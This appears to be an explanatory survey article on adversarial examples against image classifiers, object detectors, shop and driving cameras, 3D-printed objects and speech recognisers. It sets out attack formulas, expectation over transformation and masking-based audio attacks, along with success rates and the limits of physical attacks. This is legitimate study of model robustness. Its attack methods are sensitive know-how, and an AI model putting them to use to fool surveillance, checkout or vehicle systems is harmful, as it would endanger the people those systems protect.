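# Adversarial examples beyond image classifiers: speech recognition, physical objects, X-ray screening and 3D face recognition

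## Adversarial examples, and the path from sensor to decision

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while a person would still read the input correctly or notice nothing. The alteration is called the perturbation. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person. GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs, labelled the original "panda" but the altered copy "gibbon", as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

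Researchers have since tried the same kind of attack on sound recordings, solid objects, X-ray scans of bags and the light that a depth camera projects onto a face. Success there would matter more than it does with image files, because the software may be steering a car or deciding who gets through a door. It is also harder to establish, because the altered input has to pass through a real sensor and the model is only one part of a larger product.

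The term "adversarial examples" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found such perturbations for every image tried, on every network studied. In its tests on handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits barely legible still left about half of them correctly classified, while computed perturbations about one sixteenth as strong reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. A year later, Goodfellow and his co-authors published a fast method for generating adversarial examples and an explanation for why they occur. Theorists are still working on the explanation, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent contribution whose title gives the result.

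### What the attacker has to solve

Write x for the input (a list of numbers, such as pixel values or the successive samples of a sound file), y for the correct output, f for the model and δ for the perturbation. The loss L is the number that training pushes down. It is small when the model's output is right and large when it is wrong. An untargeted attacker, who will settle for any wrong output, solves

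maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the budget. For images the usual measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 4/255 of the full range is tight, and 16/255 is loose. A targeted attacker wants one particular wrong output t, and makes it as probable as possible within the same budget:

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

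Szegedy and his co-authors instead looked for the smallest δ that produces t. Whether a targeted or an untargeted attack is worth pursuing depends on the task. Someone hiding a knife only needs the scanner to miss it. For speech recognition, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that untargeted attacks typically just produce misspellings, so the interesting attacks are targeted.

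The budget is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change, and outside image files it is often a poor one. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) instead defines adversarial examples by treating the model and a human as two classifiers. An altered input is adversarial if the model's answer changes, the human's does not, and the human perceives the altered input as close to the original. This definition suits physical cases better. A sticker on a stop sign is easy to see and changes some pixels greatly, but a driver still reads STOP.

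To solve either problem the attacker uses the gradient, which is a list with one entry per input value. Each entry gives the direction and the rate at which the loss would move if that one value rose slightly. Developers compute gradients with respect to the model's weights in order to train it; an attacker runs the same machinery with respect to the input. Goodfellow's recipe is a single step,

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

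so that every pixel goes up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. Attackers now usually take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one and trim the total back to the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that this beats the single step.

Goodfellow and his co-authors used a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain how such small changes can add up to a wrong label. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with n even when ε stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007 the score moves by about 10.5, although no pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size raises some terms and lowers others, so its effects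 cancel out on average. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. The success of their crude one-step attack on many networks is decent evidence for this.

### What the attacker knows

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system and treats them as a worst case for testing. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use only interfaces open to ordinary users. Gray-box attackers fall in between, for example by knowing the architecture but not the weights.

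A black-box attacker can send many queries and estimate the gradient from how the outputs change. Often it is easier to build the attack on a surrogate, a model the attacker does know, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning it also works on the real target. Szegedy and his co-authors tested transfer between six small digit classifiers. Depending on the pair, between 2% and 87% of the perturbed digits fooled the second model. The 87% came from two linear models that differed in a single training setting. Between two neural networks that differed only in width, the rates were 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other.

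The usual way of measuring transfer rates overstates how well attacks transfer. For examples built against a surrogate F_s and tested on a target F_t, the untargeted attack success rate is the share of test inputs for which F_t gives something other than y, and the targeted rate is the share for which it gives exactly t. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object that the common test is untargeted with a budget of 16/255, where a high rate may only show that a badly degraded image is hard to classify. They prefer a budget of 4/255 and count only inputs that every system classified correctly before the attack. Under that budget, most targeted attacks almost never transfer.

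In the same experiments, an attack built against one purifier (software that cleans an image before the classifier receives it) worked on average 80.4% of the time against a range of other purifiers, at 4/255. All of those systems used the same classifier, so the figure measures only transfer between purifiers. Still, keeping the choice of purifier secret seems to give defenders very little protection.

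### The chain from object to action

A digital attack feeds altered data straight to the model. A physical attack alters something in the world, and that alteration must still work after passing through the sensor and any processing before the model. Its effect on the model's output must then survive any later steps before it has a consequence.

| Link | What happens there | What can stop the attack |
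| --- | --- | --- |
| Object or sound | The attacker prints, builds, projects or plays the perturbation | Ink, plastic or a loudspeaker cannot reproduce it; the attacker cannot get it into place |
| Sensor | A camera, microphone, scanner or depth sensor turns it into numbers | Distance, angle, lighting, background noise, movement, limited precision |
| Signal processing | Software crops, rescales, filters or compresses the data | The processing removes detail that the attack needs |
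| Model | The model outputs a label, a transcript or a set of detected objects | The product's model differs too much from the surrogate |
| Decision rule | Software combines scores, often over time, into one verdict | The score misses a threshold; a few correct readings outweigh many wrong ones |
| Other checks | A second sensor, a map or a password confirms or contradicts the verdict | The sources disagree and the system discards the false one |
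| Human | A driver, guard or screener watches | Somebody notices |
| Action | The car brakes, the door opens, the bag goes through | The error comes too early, too late or too far away to matter |

The perturbation in the panda example is only as large as the smallest step in the image file format, so paper, daylight and a lens would probably swamp it. Attackers in the physical world therefore make larger changes. They choose changes that work on average over many simulated viewing or listening conditions, a method called expectation over transformation. Even with this method, the attacker has to fix a printed patch in advance, while a moving car's view of it keeps changing.

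Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic account of the lower rows in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against self-driving cars, drones and ground robots. For each type of attack, they traced the route from the sensor to a physical consequence and listed the conditions that must hold along it. Many attacks can have a physical consequence only if the camera is the sole sensor, or if the software gives the attacked sensor more weight than the others when it merges their data. A misread traffic sign leads to a violation only in some scenes, and only if the car has no map data to check the sign against.

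Later stages can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a fake vehicle injected into the data of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The fake has to appear very close to trigger hard braking directly, and placing one within 5 metres of a modern lidar is difficult. But if a fake vehicle at medium range moves and persists over many frames, the car's tracking software registers it. The prediction software then forecasts a collision, and the planner brakes.

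That example is a sensor attack, not an adversarial example. The attacker fires laser pulses timed to look like genuine reflections, and the sensor reports an object that is not there. Forged satellite signals that shift a vehicle's computed position work the same way, as does sound that disturbs a motion sensor. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also distinguish the two in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world. One useful test is whether a competent person looking at the same sensor data would also be fooled. If so, the model has no special weakness and better training will not help, but timing checks or coded laser pulses might. An attack can also combine the two kinds. Zhang and colleagues list one that uses sound to distort a camera's image and a printed patch to exploit the distortion.

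### A rate for a model is not a rate for a product

Most published attack success rates only cover the path up to the fourth row of the table. These are component-level results, which show a failure of the model alone, whereas a system-level result shows a failure of the whole product, including its other checks and the people who operate it. Zhang and colleagues write, "Component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm".

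Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors also make a car run them. They printed full-size signs carrying published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then fed those detection rates into a driving simulator with tracking, planning and control software, and ran it ten times at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The attacks' success rates against the detectors alone ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign. At 30 mph a car needs about 15 metres to brake, and just before that point one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, by which time the tracker was already following it.

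The 71.2% averages the misses over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest bands that detector, an old one, also missed the unaltered sign. By the same measure, an unaltered stop sign would have an "attack success rate" of about 66%.

The car is still not safe. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around braking distance and the rest of the driving software, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. Their simulator dropped detections at random within each distance band, but real failures may last for many frames in a row, which would be harder for a tracker to compensate for.

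The same group then tested cars on sale in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They drove four popular models past altered stop and speed-limit signs on a rooftop car park, three times for each of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate model. The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the papers that had introduced the attacks. Both successful combinations involved the stop sign and the same car, although the original papers had reported transfer rates of only 18.9% and 46.1% for those methods. Component-level tests can therefore overstate or understate an attack's success against a whole car.

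Part of the explanation is a decision rule used by three of the four cars. Once they had detected a sign for a single second, they remembered it until they had driven past its position, even if that took a minute or more. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment of the approach, whereas one that plants a phantom sign has to succeed only once. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of N independent moments, it hides a sign with probability pᴺ and plants a phantom with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Over ten moments, an attack that works 90% of the time hides the sign on only 35% of approaches, while one that works 10% of the time plants a phantom on 65% of them. Successive video frames are far from independent, so these numbers indicate only the direction of the effect. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every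 attack and the one car that the attacks fooled had it.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) reaches a similar view about surveillance cameras. It recommends that attack papers report whether the effect lasts, whether it holds across different kinds of sensor, and whether anyone could realistically wear or carry the object that produces it.

### Testing a defence

Some researchers propose a filter or detector, test it against earlier attacks, and report that the attacks fail, but those attacks weren't designed to defeat it. The relevant test is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, with knowledge of how it works.

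Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which had already undergone some adaptive testing by their designers. One of them protected speech recognition. It transcribed a clip, transcribed the opening part separately, and raised an alarm if the second transcript did not match the beginning of the first. Its designers had tried adaptive attacks on it with limited success. Tramèr and colleagues added the check to the quantity they were optimising, for openings of a quarter, half and three quarters of the clip at once, and fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. The defence raised the typical size of the largest change to any sound sample only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536.

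Defences against adversarial examples are normally broken. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. It also tests whether AI agents can break defences given only a paper and its code. The best agent succeeded against 21% of 51 real implementations. The agents used models from early 2025, so the figure is best treated as a lower bound on what newer agents can do.

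## Solid objects that a camera misreads

The best-known adversarial object is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labels "rifle" from most sides. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues made it on a commercial colour 3D printer for *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), changing only the turtle's paint. Researchers had already printed adversarial images on paper, but these tended to fail once the camera moved.

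### Why the first printed attacks failed

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They knew the classifier's internals but did not design the perturbations to survive the camera. With the one-step method and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the classifier correctly identified 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images, compared with 79.8% of the photographed clean ones. Subtler perturbations survived less often. For one many-step attack with a budget of 4/255, about 90% of the images that fooled the classifier as files no longer did so when photographed.

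These conditions were easy for an attacker. The photographer pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, and software used codes in the page's corners to warp each photograph back into a flat square of the original size. This removed most of the effects of tilt and distance before the classifier received the picture.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. They then ran an object detector, a model that finds things in a picture and draws a box around each, on the photographs. At half a metre, the detector found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by a perturbation computed in many steps. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference, but the detector was also missing most of the clean signs.

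Because a camera has a fixed number of pixels, each pixel averages a larger area of paper as the page moves farther away, and a fine pattern of light and dark dots blends into its mean colour. But some coarser perturbations worked better at 1.5 metres than at half a metre, so each seems to have had a distance at which it worked best. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

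### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues published their answer in the same month. They built the simulated views into the optimisation of the object's texture:

maximise over x′: E_{v∼V} [ log P(y* | v(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(v(x′)) − LAB(v(x))‖₂ ]

- x is the original texture, the flat image that the printer wraps around the object, and x′ is the altered texture.
- v is one view. It turns a texture into the picture that a camera would take from one position, in one light, with some noise. V is the distribution from which the attacker draws views, and E_{v∼V} is the average over that distribution.
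- P(y* | v(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong label, y*, when it receives that picture. Because of the logarithm, a view with a probability near zero costs a lot, while further gains on a view that already succeeds add little.
- ‖LAB(v(x′)) − LAB(v(x))‖₂ is the difference in colour between the altered and the original object in that view. LAB is a colour space in which equal distances look about equally large to people.
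- λ is the price of a visible change. It replaces the fixed budget ε with a cost.

For a fixed pose, the picture is v(x) = Mx + b, where x is the texture and b is the background. Each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus the background, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the texture is easy to compute. At each step, the program averages the loss over 40 poses, at least 8 of them new, and adjusts the texture.

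An invented example shows why averaging changes the solution. Suppose a model scores a turtle from three sides, with positive scores for "rifle" and negative scores for "turtle". The attacker can lighten or darken two spots on the shell by amounts a and b, each between −1 and +1.

| View | Score | Unaltered (a = 0, b = 0) | Built for the front (a = 1, b = 1) | Built for the average (a = 1, b = −1) |
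| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front | −1 + 3a + b | −1, turtle | 3, rifle | 1, rifle |
| Left | −1 + a − 3b | −1, turtle | −3, turtle | 3, rifle |
| Right | −1 + a − 2b | −1, turtle | −2, turtle | 2, rifle |
| Average | −1 + 1.67a − 1.33b | −1 | −0.67 | 2 |

An attacker who has only the front view lightens both spots, because lightening either one raises the score there. This works from the front but fails from both sides, where lightening the second spot lowers the score. The averaged formula has a minus sign in front of b, so an attacker using it darkens the second spot instead. The front score drops from 3 to 1, but the classifier now labels the turtle a rifle from all three views.

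The attacker accepts a weaker attack from the front so that it works from other angles. Athalye and colleagues report that covering a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, and that for some ranges no perturbation works. For instance, no texture can work if the "view" replaces every pixel with a random value.

### The turtle and the baseball

For the physical objects, Athalye and colleagues simulated every rotation, brightness from half to double, and camera noise. They also simulated errors of up to 30% in the strength of each colour, because the printer's colours varied between prints. They targeted Inception-v3, a standard photograph classifier whose internals they knew.

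The researchers began in simulation, with ten 3D models and 20 randomly chosen wrong labels for each, making a texture for every pairing. Over 100 random poses per texture, the classifier gave the chosen label 83.4% of the time on average. The standard deviation was 21.7 percentage points, so some textures did far worse than others. They then printed two objects, a turtle meant to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball meant to be classified as "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving the camera up and down.

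| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so neither the printing nor the photography explains the errors. When it didn't choose the target label, it often chose a related one. "Revolver" and "holster" were the next most common labels for the turtle, and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery".

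This settles Lu and colleagues' question, at least for viewing angle. The evidence is weaker for distance, which had made the attacks with printed stop signs fail. The simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3 units from the object, and the published results do not separate near photographs from far ones. Athalye and colleagues also concluded that adversarial objects are a practical concern for real-world systems, but they did not test such a system. They attacked a classifier that had to give one label to a picture of one object, and they knew everything about that classifier.

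### Patches and the moving camera

Repainting a whole object is a lot of work, and a sticker is easier. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers a limited area and can change the colours there as much as the attacker likes. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, stuck such patches on a laptop, a book, an envelope, a binder and three road signs, and photographed each from about 300 positions. The attackers again knew the classifier's internals and wanted one particular wrong label. Overall they got it in 45.3% of the photographs, but the rate depended heavily on where the camera stood:

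| Distance | Less than 15° off centre | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | no figure |

The 66.9% is odd because a patch should not work best at a steep angle. With only seven objects, one or two could largely determine the figure in a cell. The other figures fit the expected pattern, in which the attack weakens when the patch is smaller in the picture or turned away from the camera.

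Yuan and Zhang also built 3D reconstructions of real scenes, in which they could vary one thing at a time. Patches made without expectation over transformation almost never succeeded outside the view they were built for. Simulating rotation, scale and perspective gave most of the benefit, while simulating only blur, noise and compression gave almost none. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at long range and steep angles. A common shortcut is to warp a flat patch and paste it into a picture. For close, steep views, this shortcut predicted 59.9% success, but the real patch's success rate was 0.2%.

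Physical tests are hard to compare because people move and light changes. To make their tests repeatable, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, put a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting, and showed each patch in exactly the same place. A black screen and a patch of random noise served as controls. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres and from up to 45 degrees to either side, and recorded a person detector's confidence that somebody was there.

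Their own patches are blocks of uniform colour, which should blur less with distance than fine patterns do, and they worked better than an older design at most distances and angles. Every patch tended to work less well with distance, but with large unexplained spikes, and Bagley and colleagues call the performance of physical attacks erratic. The set-up also made the attack easier, since a screen has no ink errors. The patches mostly failed when real people tried them in harder poses and positions.

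The attack transferred even less well to detectors that the attackers had not used. On image files, the best patch cut the known detector's average precision (a score that falls as a detector misses objects or raises false alarms) from 100 to 16.3, but three larger detectors still scored 66 to 78 against the same patch. Bagley and colleagues repeated the transfer tests physically but did not publish the figures because the results were not good enough to report.

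Some attackers have gone back to covering a whole object. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which studies robots that handle objects on a table, notes that a flat patch shrinks and distorts at wide angles while a solid object keeps about the same apparent size. *Tex3D* (2026) compares the two approaches against robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In physical tests, the robots failed 67% to 68% of tasks when the object had an adversarial texture. They failed 41% to 51% with flat patches, or 50% to 57% when the patches were made using expectation over transformation.

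### A shop without staff

*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies patch attacks on unmanned shops, where they might be profitable. These shops use cameras to work out what a customer takes. Some operators have cut costs by dropping other sensors, and Na and colleagues report that Amazon replaced depth cameras and weight sensors with ordinary colour cameras in 2023. The researchers built a shelf with a webcam above real snacks and realistic model fruit, trained a detector on 21 kinds of snack and 10 kinds of fruit, and attached printed patches. They scored each case over 150 consecutive video frames.

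| Aim of the patch | Snacks | Fruit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide a product | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Make a product appear that is not there | 24.0% | 44.6% |
| Turn one product into another | 10.1% | 10.2% |

Hiding a product is easiest because the patch only has to lower the detector's scores. To turn one product into another, it has to lower the true label's score and raise a chosen label's score from almost zero, while the detector keeps drawing a box of the right size. The averages mask large differences between products. The patches never made a false item appear for some target products, but for a few others they worked on most of the objects tested. Even when a swap failed, the detector often missed the product or gave it a third label.

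Random-noise patches caused errors in only four of the 150 frames for one snack and two for one fruit, so the patches in the table did more than cover the goods. But 150 consecutive frames of a still shelf are closer to one trial than to 150, and each test used only five products. The test also covered only the detector. It included no billing software, no customer reaching across the shelf, and no weight sensor, which would register a missing packet whatever the camera reported.

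The attackers also had access to the shop detector's internals. On image files, Na and colleagues tried patches built on a different detector. These hid about 50% of snacks and 55% of fruit, but random noise of the same size already hid 34% and 39%, and the other two aims succeeded about 1% of the time. When the attackers instead queried the shop's detector many times and trained a copy on its outputs, hiding rose to 72% for snacks and 65% for fruit. However, the copy was a larger version of the same detector, and few thieves could count on such a close match.

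An attacker can also do without a surrogate. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, used only the detector's confidence scores to choose a patch's position, size and pattern. In tests on image files, they suppressed the correct label in 77.5% of cases for one common detector. They counted a success only if confidence in that label fell below 0.10 on the untransformed image, because an attack's average result over simulated views can improve while the detector still labels the camera's picture correctly.

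Their printed test was much smaller. With the patch on a bottle, the detector labeled it "chair" from the front and "TV monitor" at a slight tilt. It still labeled two other bottles "bottle", with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but drew the box in the wrong place. MohajerAnsari and colleagues present these two results as transfer to new objects, but neither would have passed their digital test.

### Patch or mere obstruction

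A sticker can make a detector fail simply by covering part of an object. To control for this, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, counted only images in which the model still found a person with a plain grey square, the same size as the adversarial patch, on their torso. They applied all patches digitally and built each one with full knowledge of its target model. Six object detectors failed on 18% to 78% of the images. Five small vision-language models, which take a picture with a written request and answer in text, failed on 9% to 58%, so the newer kind of model is not reliably safer. When they failed, some of these models rarely returned nothing and instead returned a well-formed box in the wrong place, which gives the software that uses it no sign of trouble.

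Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, made vehicle-roof decals to fool cameras looking down from the air, using only colours their printer could reproduce. In simulations against object detectors, the decals never beat a control of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points, so most of the apparent success came from having any object on the roof. A test with printed decals detected no effect, but it was too small to be conclusive. It could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%.

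### Paint only matters to a camera

Every model attacked in these experiments takes ordinary colour images as input. The turtle shows that an adversarial perturbation can survive printing, lighting, camera noise and a change of angle, but not that systems using other kinds of sensor have the same weakness. The attack changes only the turtle's colouring, so a sensor that measures only shape would record an ordinary turtle. Attackers need a different perturbation for each kind of sensor, such as printed metal objects for X-ray scanners or printed face coverings for depth cameras, and each has to be demonstrated separately.

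## Recordings that a speech recogniser transcribes as another sentence

An adversarial recording is a sound file with a quiet, computed sound added so that speech-recognition software transcribes a sentence nobody spoke. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gave the first demonstration with arbitrary sentences. The attack was white-box, meaning it used knowledge of the model's internals, and the altered file was fed directly to the software rather than played aloud.

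### From waveform to letters

The attack targeted Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser built around a neural network. Its input is a recording stored as 16,000 numbers per second, each between −32,768 and 32,767. The software cuts the recording into 50 short frames per second and measures each frame's energy at different pitches. The network processes the frames in order, keeping information from earlier ones. For each frame, it assigns a probability to each of 28 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, and a blank, written ε, which means "no new letter here".

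People hold most sounds for several frames, so the network's row of symbols is much longer than the text. To get the text, the software merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. The row a a b ε ε b, where ε is the blank, becomes "abb". Without the blanks between them, the two b's would merge into one.

Many rows collapse to the same text, and the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its rows. Suppose a clip has only two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6:

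| Row | Probability | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a a | 0.16 | a |
| a ε | 0.24 | a |
| ε a | 0.24 | a |
| ε ε | 0.36 | (nothing) |

The text "a" has a total probability of 0.64, although the most probable single row is two blanks. A greedy decoder, which takes the top symbol in each frame, would return nothing here, while a beam search, which follows many rows at once, would return "a". In training, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the correct text's probability, called the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. An attacker can minimise the same loss for a different sentence.

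### Why a sentence is harder than a label

An image classifier assigns a probability to each label in a fixed list, so the attacker only has to make one label the most probable. A speech recogniser has no fixed list of sentences. It has 28 possible symbols for each frame, and five seconds of audio contain 250 frames, which gives 28²⁵⁰ possible symbol sequences. The attacker has to make the recogniser output the right letters in the right order and remove the letters of the words the speaker said. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the target exactly. If an attacker got each letter of a 30-letter sentence right 99% of the time, independently, the whole sentence would be right 74% of the time.

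Goodfellow's one-step method, which works well on images, can make DeepSpeech misspell words but cannot produce a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner tracked the loss as they moved away from the original recording in the one-step direction. It fell quickly at first, then levelled off well before the target sentence appeared. They attribute this to the pitch calculation and the network's running memory, which make the recogniser's response highly nonlinear. The linear explanation of adversarial examples therefore accounts for less in speech than in images.

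### The attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner solved

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-Loss(x + δ, t) subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

- x is the original recording, δ the added sound and t the sentence the attacker wants.
- ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squares of all the samples in the added sound, so it is small when the sound is quiet.
- The CTC loss is small when the recogniser considers t a probable transcript.
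- c sets how much a gain in that probability is worth in added sound.
- dB_x(δ) is the loudness of the added sound relative to the recording, and τ is a ceiling on it.

They began with a high ceiling and adjusted δ in up to 5,000 small steps. Whenever the recogniser produced the target sentence, they lowered the ceiling and continued until they could find no solution.

The loudness measure compares the largest sample in each sound:

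dB_x(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(largest sample of δ / largest sample of x)

If the speech peaks at 10,000 and the added sound at 282, the level of the added sound relative to the speech is 20 · log₁₀(282/10,000), or −31 dB. More negative values mean a quieter perturbation. Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB, the average in their main experiment, to the difference in loudness between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

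The attack was tested on 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of speech recordings, with ten randomly chosen wrong sentences as targets for each clip. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. In 95% of them, the peak of the added sound was between 15 and 45 dB below the peak of the speech. At 15 dB below, the added sound peaks at more than a sixth of the height of the speech. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each in batches of ten.

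Other tasks needed more or less added sound:

| Task | Average level | Peak relative to the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn speech into a chosen sentence | −31 dB | 1/35 |
| The same, with a refined loss | −38 dB | 1/79 |
| Turn classical music into a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 1/10 |
| Produce 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 1/8 |
| Make the recogniser transcribe nothing | below −45 dB | under 1/178 |

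The refined loss stops optimising a letter once that letter is the most likely one, whereas the CTC loss keeps making correct letters more certain. The refined loss is reliable only against a greedy decoder. DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second because it produces one symbol per frame. At that rate the attacker has no frames for repeats or blanks. Ordinary English speech runs at roughly 15 characters per second, so a short clip can carry a much longer text than anyone could say in that time.

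Making the recogniser transcribe speech as silence is the easiest task, which partly explains why long recordings made better starting points than short ones. A long recording has more sounds to choose from, so the attacker can suppress those that don't fit the target sentence and keep those that do. Each extra character in the target required about 0.1 dB more distortion.

The altered files stopped working when Carlini and Wagner played them aloud and recorded them with a microphone. Even random noise too faint to affect the transcription of normal speech destroyed the effect. They could build examples that survived such noise by making the perturbation about 10 dB louder, and examples that survived MP3 compression by making it about 15 dB louder.

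In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied this attack on DeepSpeech to recordings of 109 speakers and checked whether speaker-verification software still recognised each voice. The software recognised every voice when the target sentence was "open the door", but with a 19-word target, two verification models recognised only 44% and 72% of the altered voices.

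### Hiding the perturbation from listeners

Peak loudness is a poor measure of whether people will hear a sound. A loud tone makes quieter tones of nearby pitch inaudible, an effect known as auditory masking. MP3 files are small partly because the encoder removes sound that the rest of the recording would mask. An attacker can add sound where the recording will mask it.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, 2018) took their hearing thresholds from the MP3 standard and attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with older statistical methods. They succeeded in up to 98% of cases. They asked 22 people to transcribe original and altered clips through headphones. The listeners' word error rate (wrongly inserted, missing or substituted words, divided by the number of words spoken)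 was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the altered clips, and nobody made out the hidden sentences. But when 30 people compared the clips' sound quality directly, they usually rated the original higher, so the changes were often audible.

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) applied masking to Lingvo, an end-to-end neural speech recogniser. One part of the network encodes the recording, and another uses that encoding to write the transcript piece by piece, rather than labelling each frame with a letter.

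The attack cuts the recording into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second and finds the strong tones in each. From these it computes a masking threshold θ(k), the level below which a person will not hear an added sound at frequency k. If p(k) is the level of the perturbation at that frequency, the penalty for audible sound is

ℓ_mask = average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, a perturbation of 35 dB there adds nothing to the sum, while one of 46 dB adds 6. The full objective is the recogniser's loss on the target sentence plus α times this penalty. Qin and colleagues found this hard to minimise from scratch, so they first looked for a small perturbation that produced the target sentence, much as Carlini and Wagner had done. They then removed the limit on its size and applied the masking penalty, raising α while the attack kept working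 and lowering it when it failed. The final perturbation can therefore be fairly strong, as long as its energy lies under louder parts of the speech.

They tried this on 1,000 audiobook clips, choosing target sentences about as long as the originals, and Lingvo transcribed every altered clip exactly as its target. It had transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake.

For the listening study, Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and had them listen through headphones. Each person did one of three tests:

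| Test | Unaltered clip | Masked perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heard background noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Judged the clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Picked the original as the more natural of two clips | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |

When people heard a single clip, the masked clips were statistically indistinguishable from clean ones. This test is closest to a real attack, because a victim has no original to compare with. People could still tell the two apart somewhat more often than chance when they heard them side by side, so "imperceptible" in the paper's title is a slight exaggeration. None of the masked files worked in a simulated room with echoes.

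### Spoken commands, without gradients

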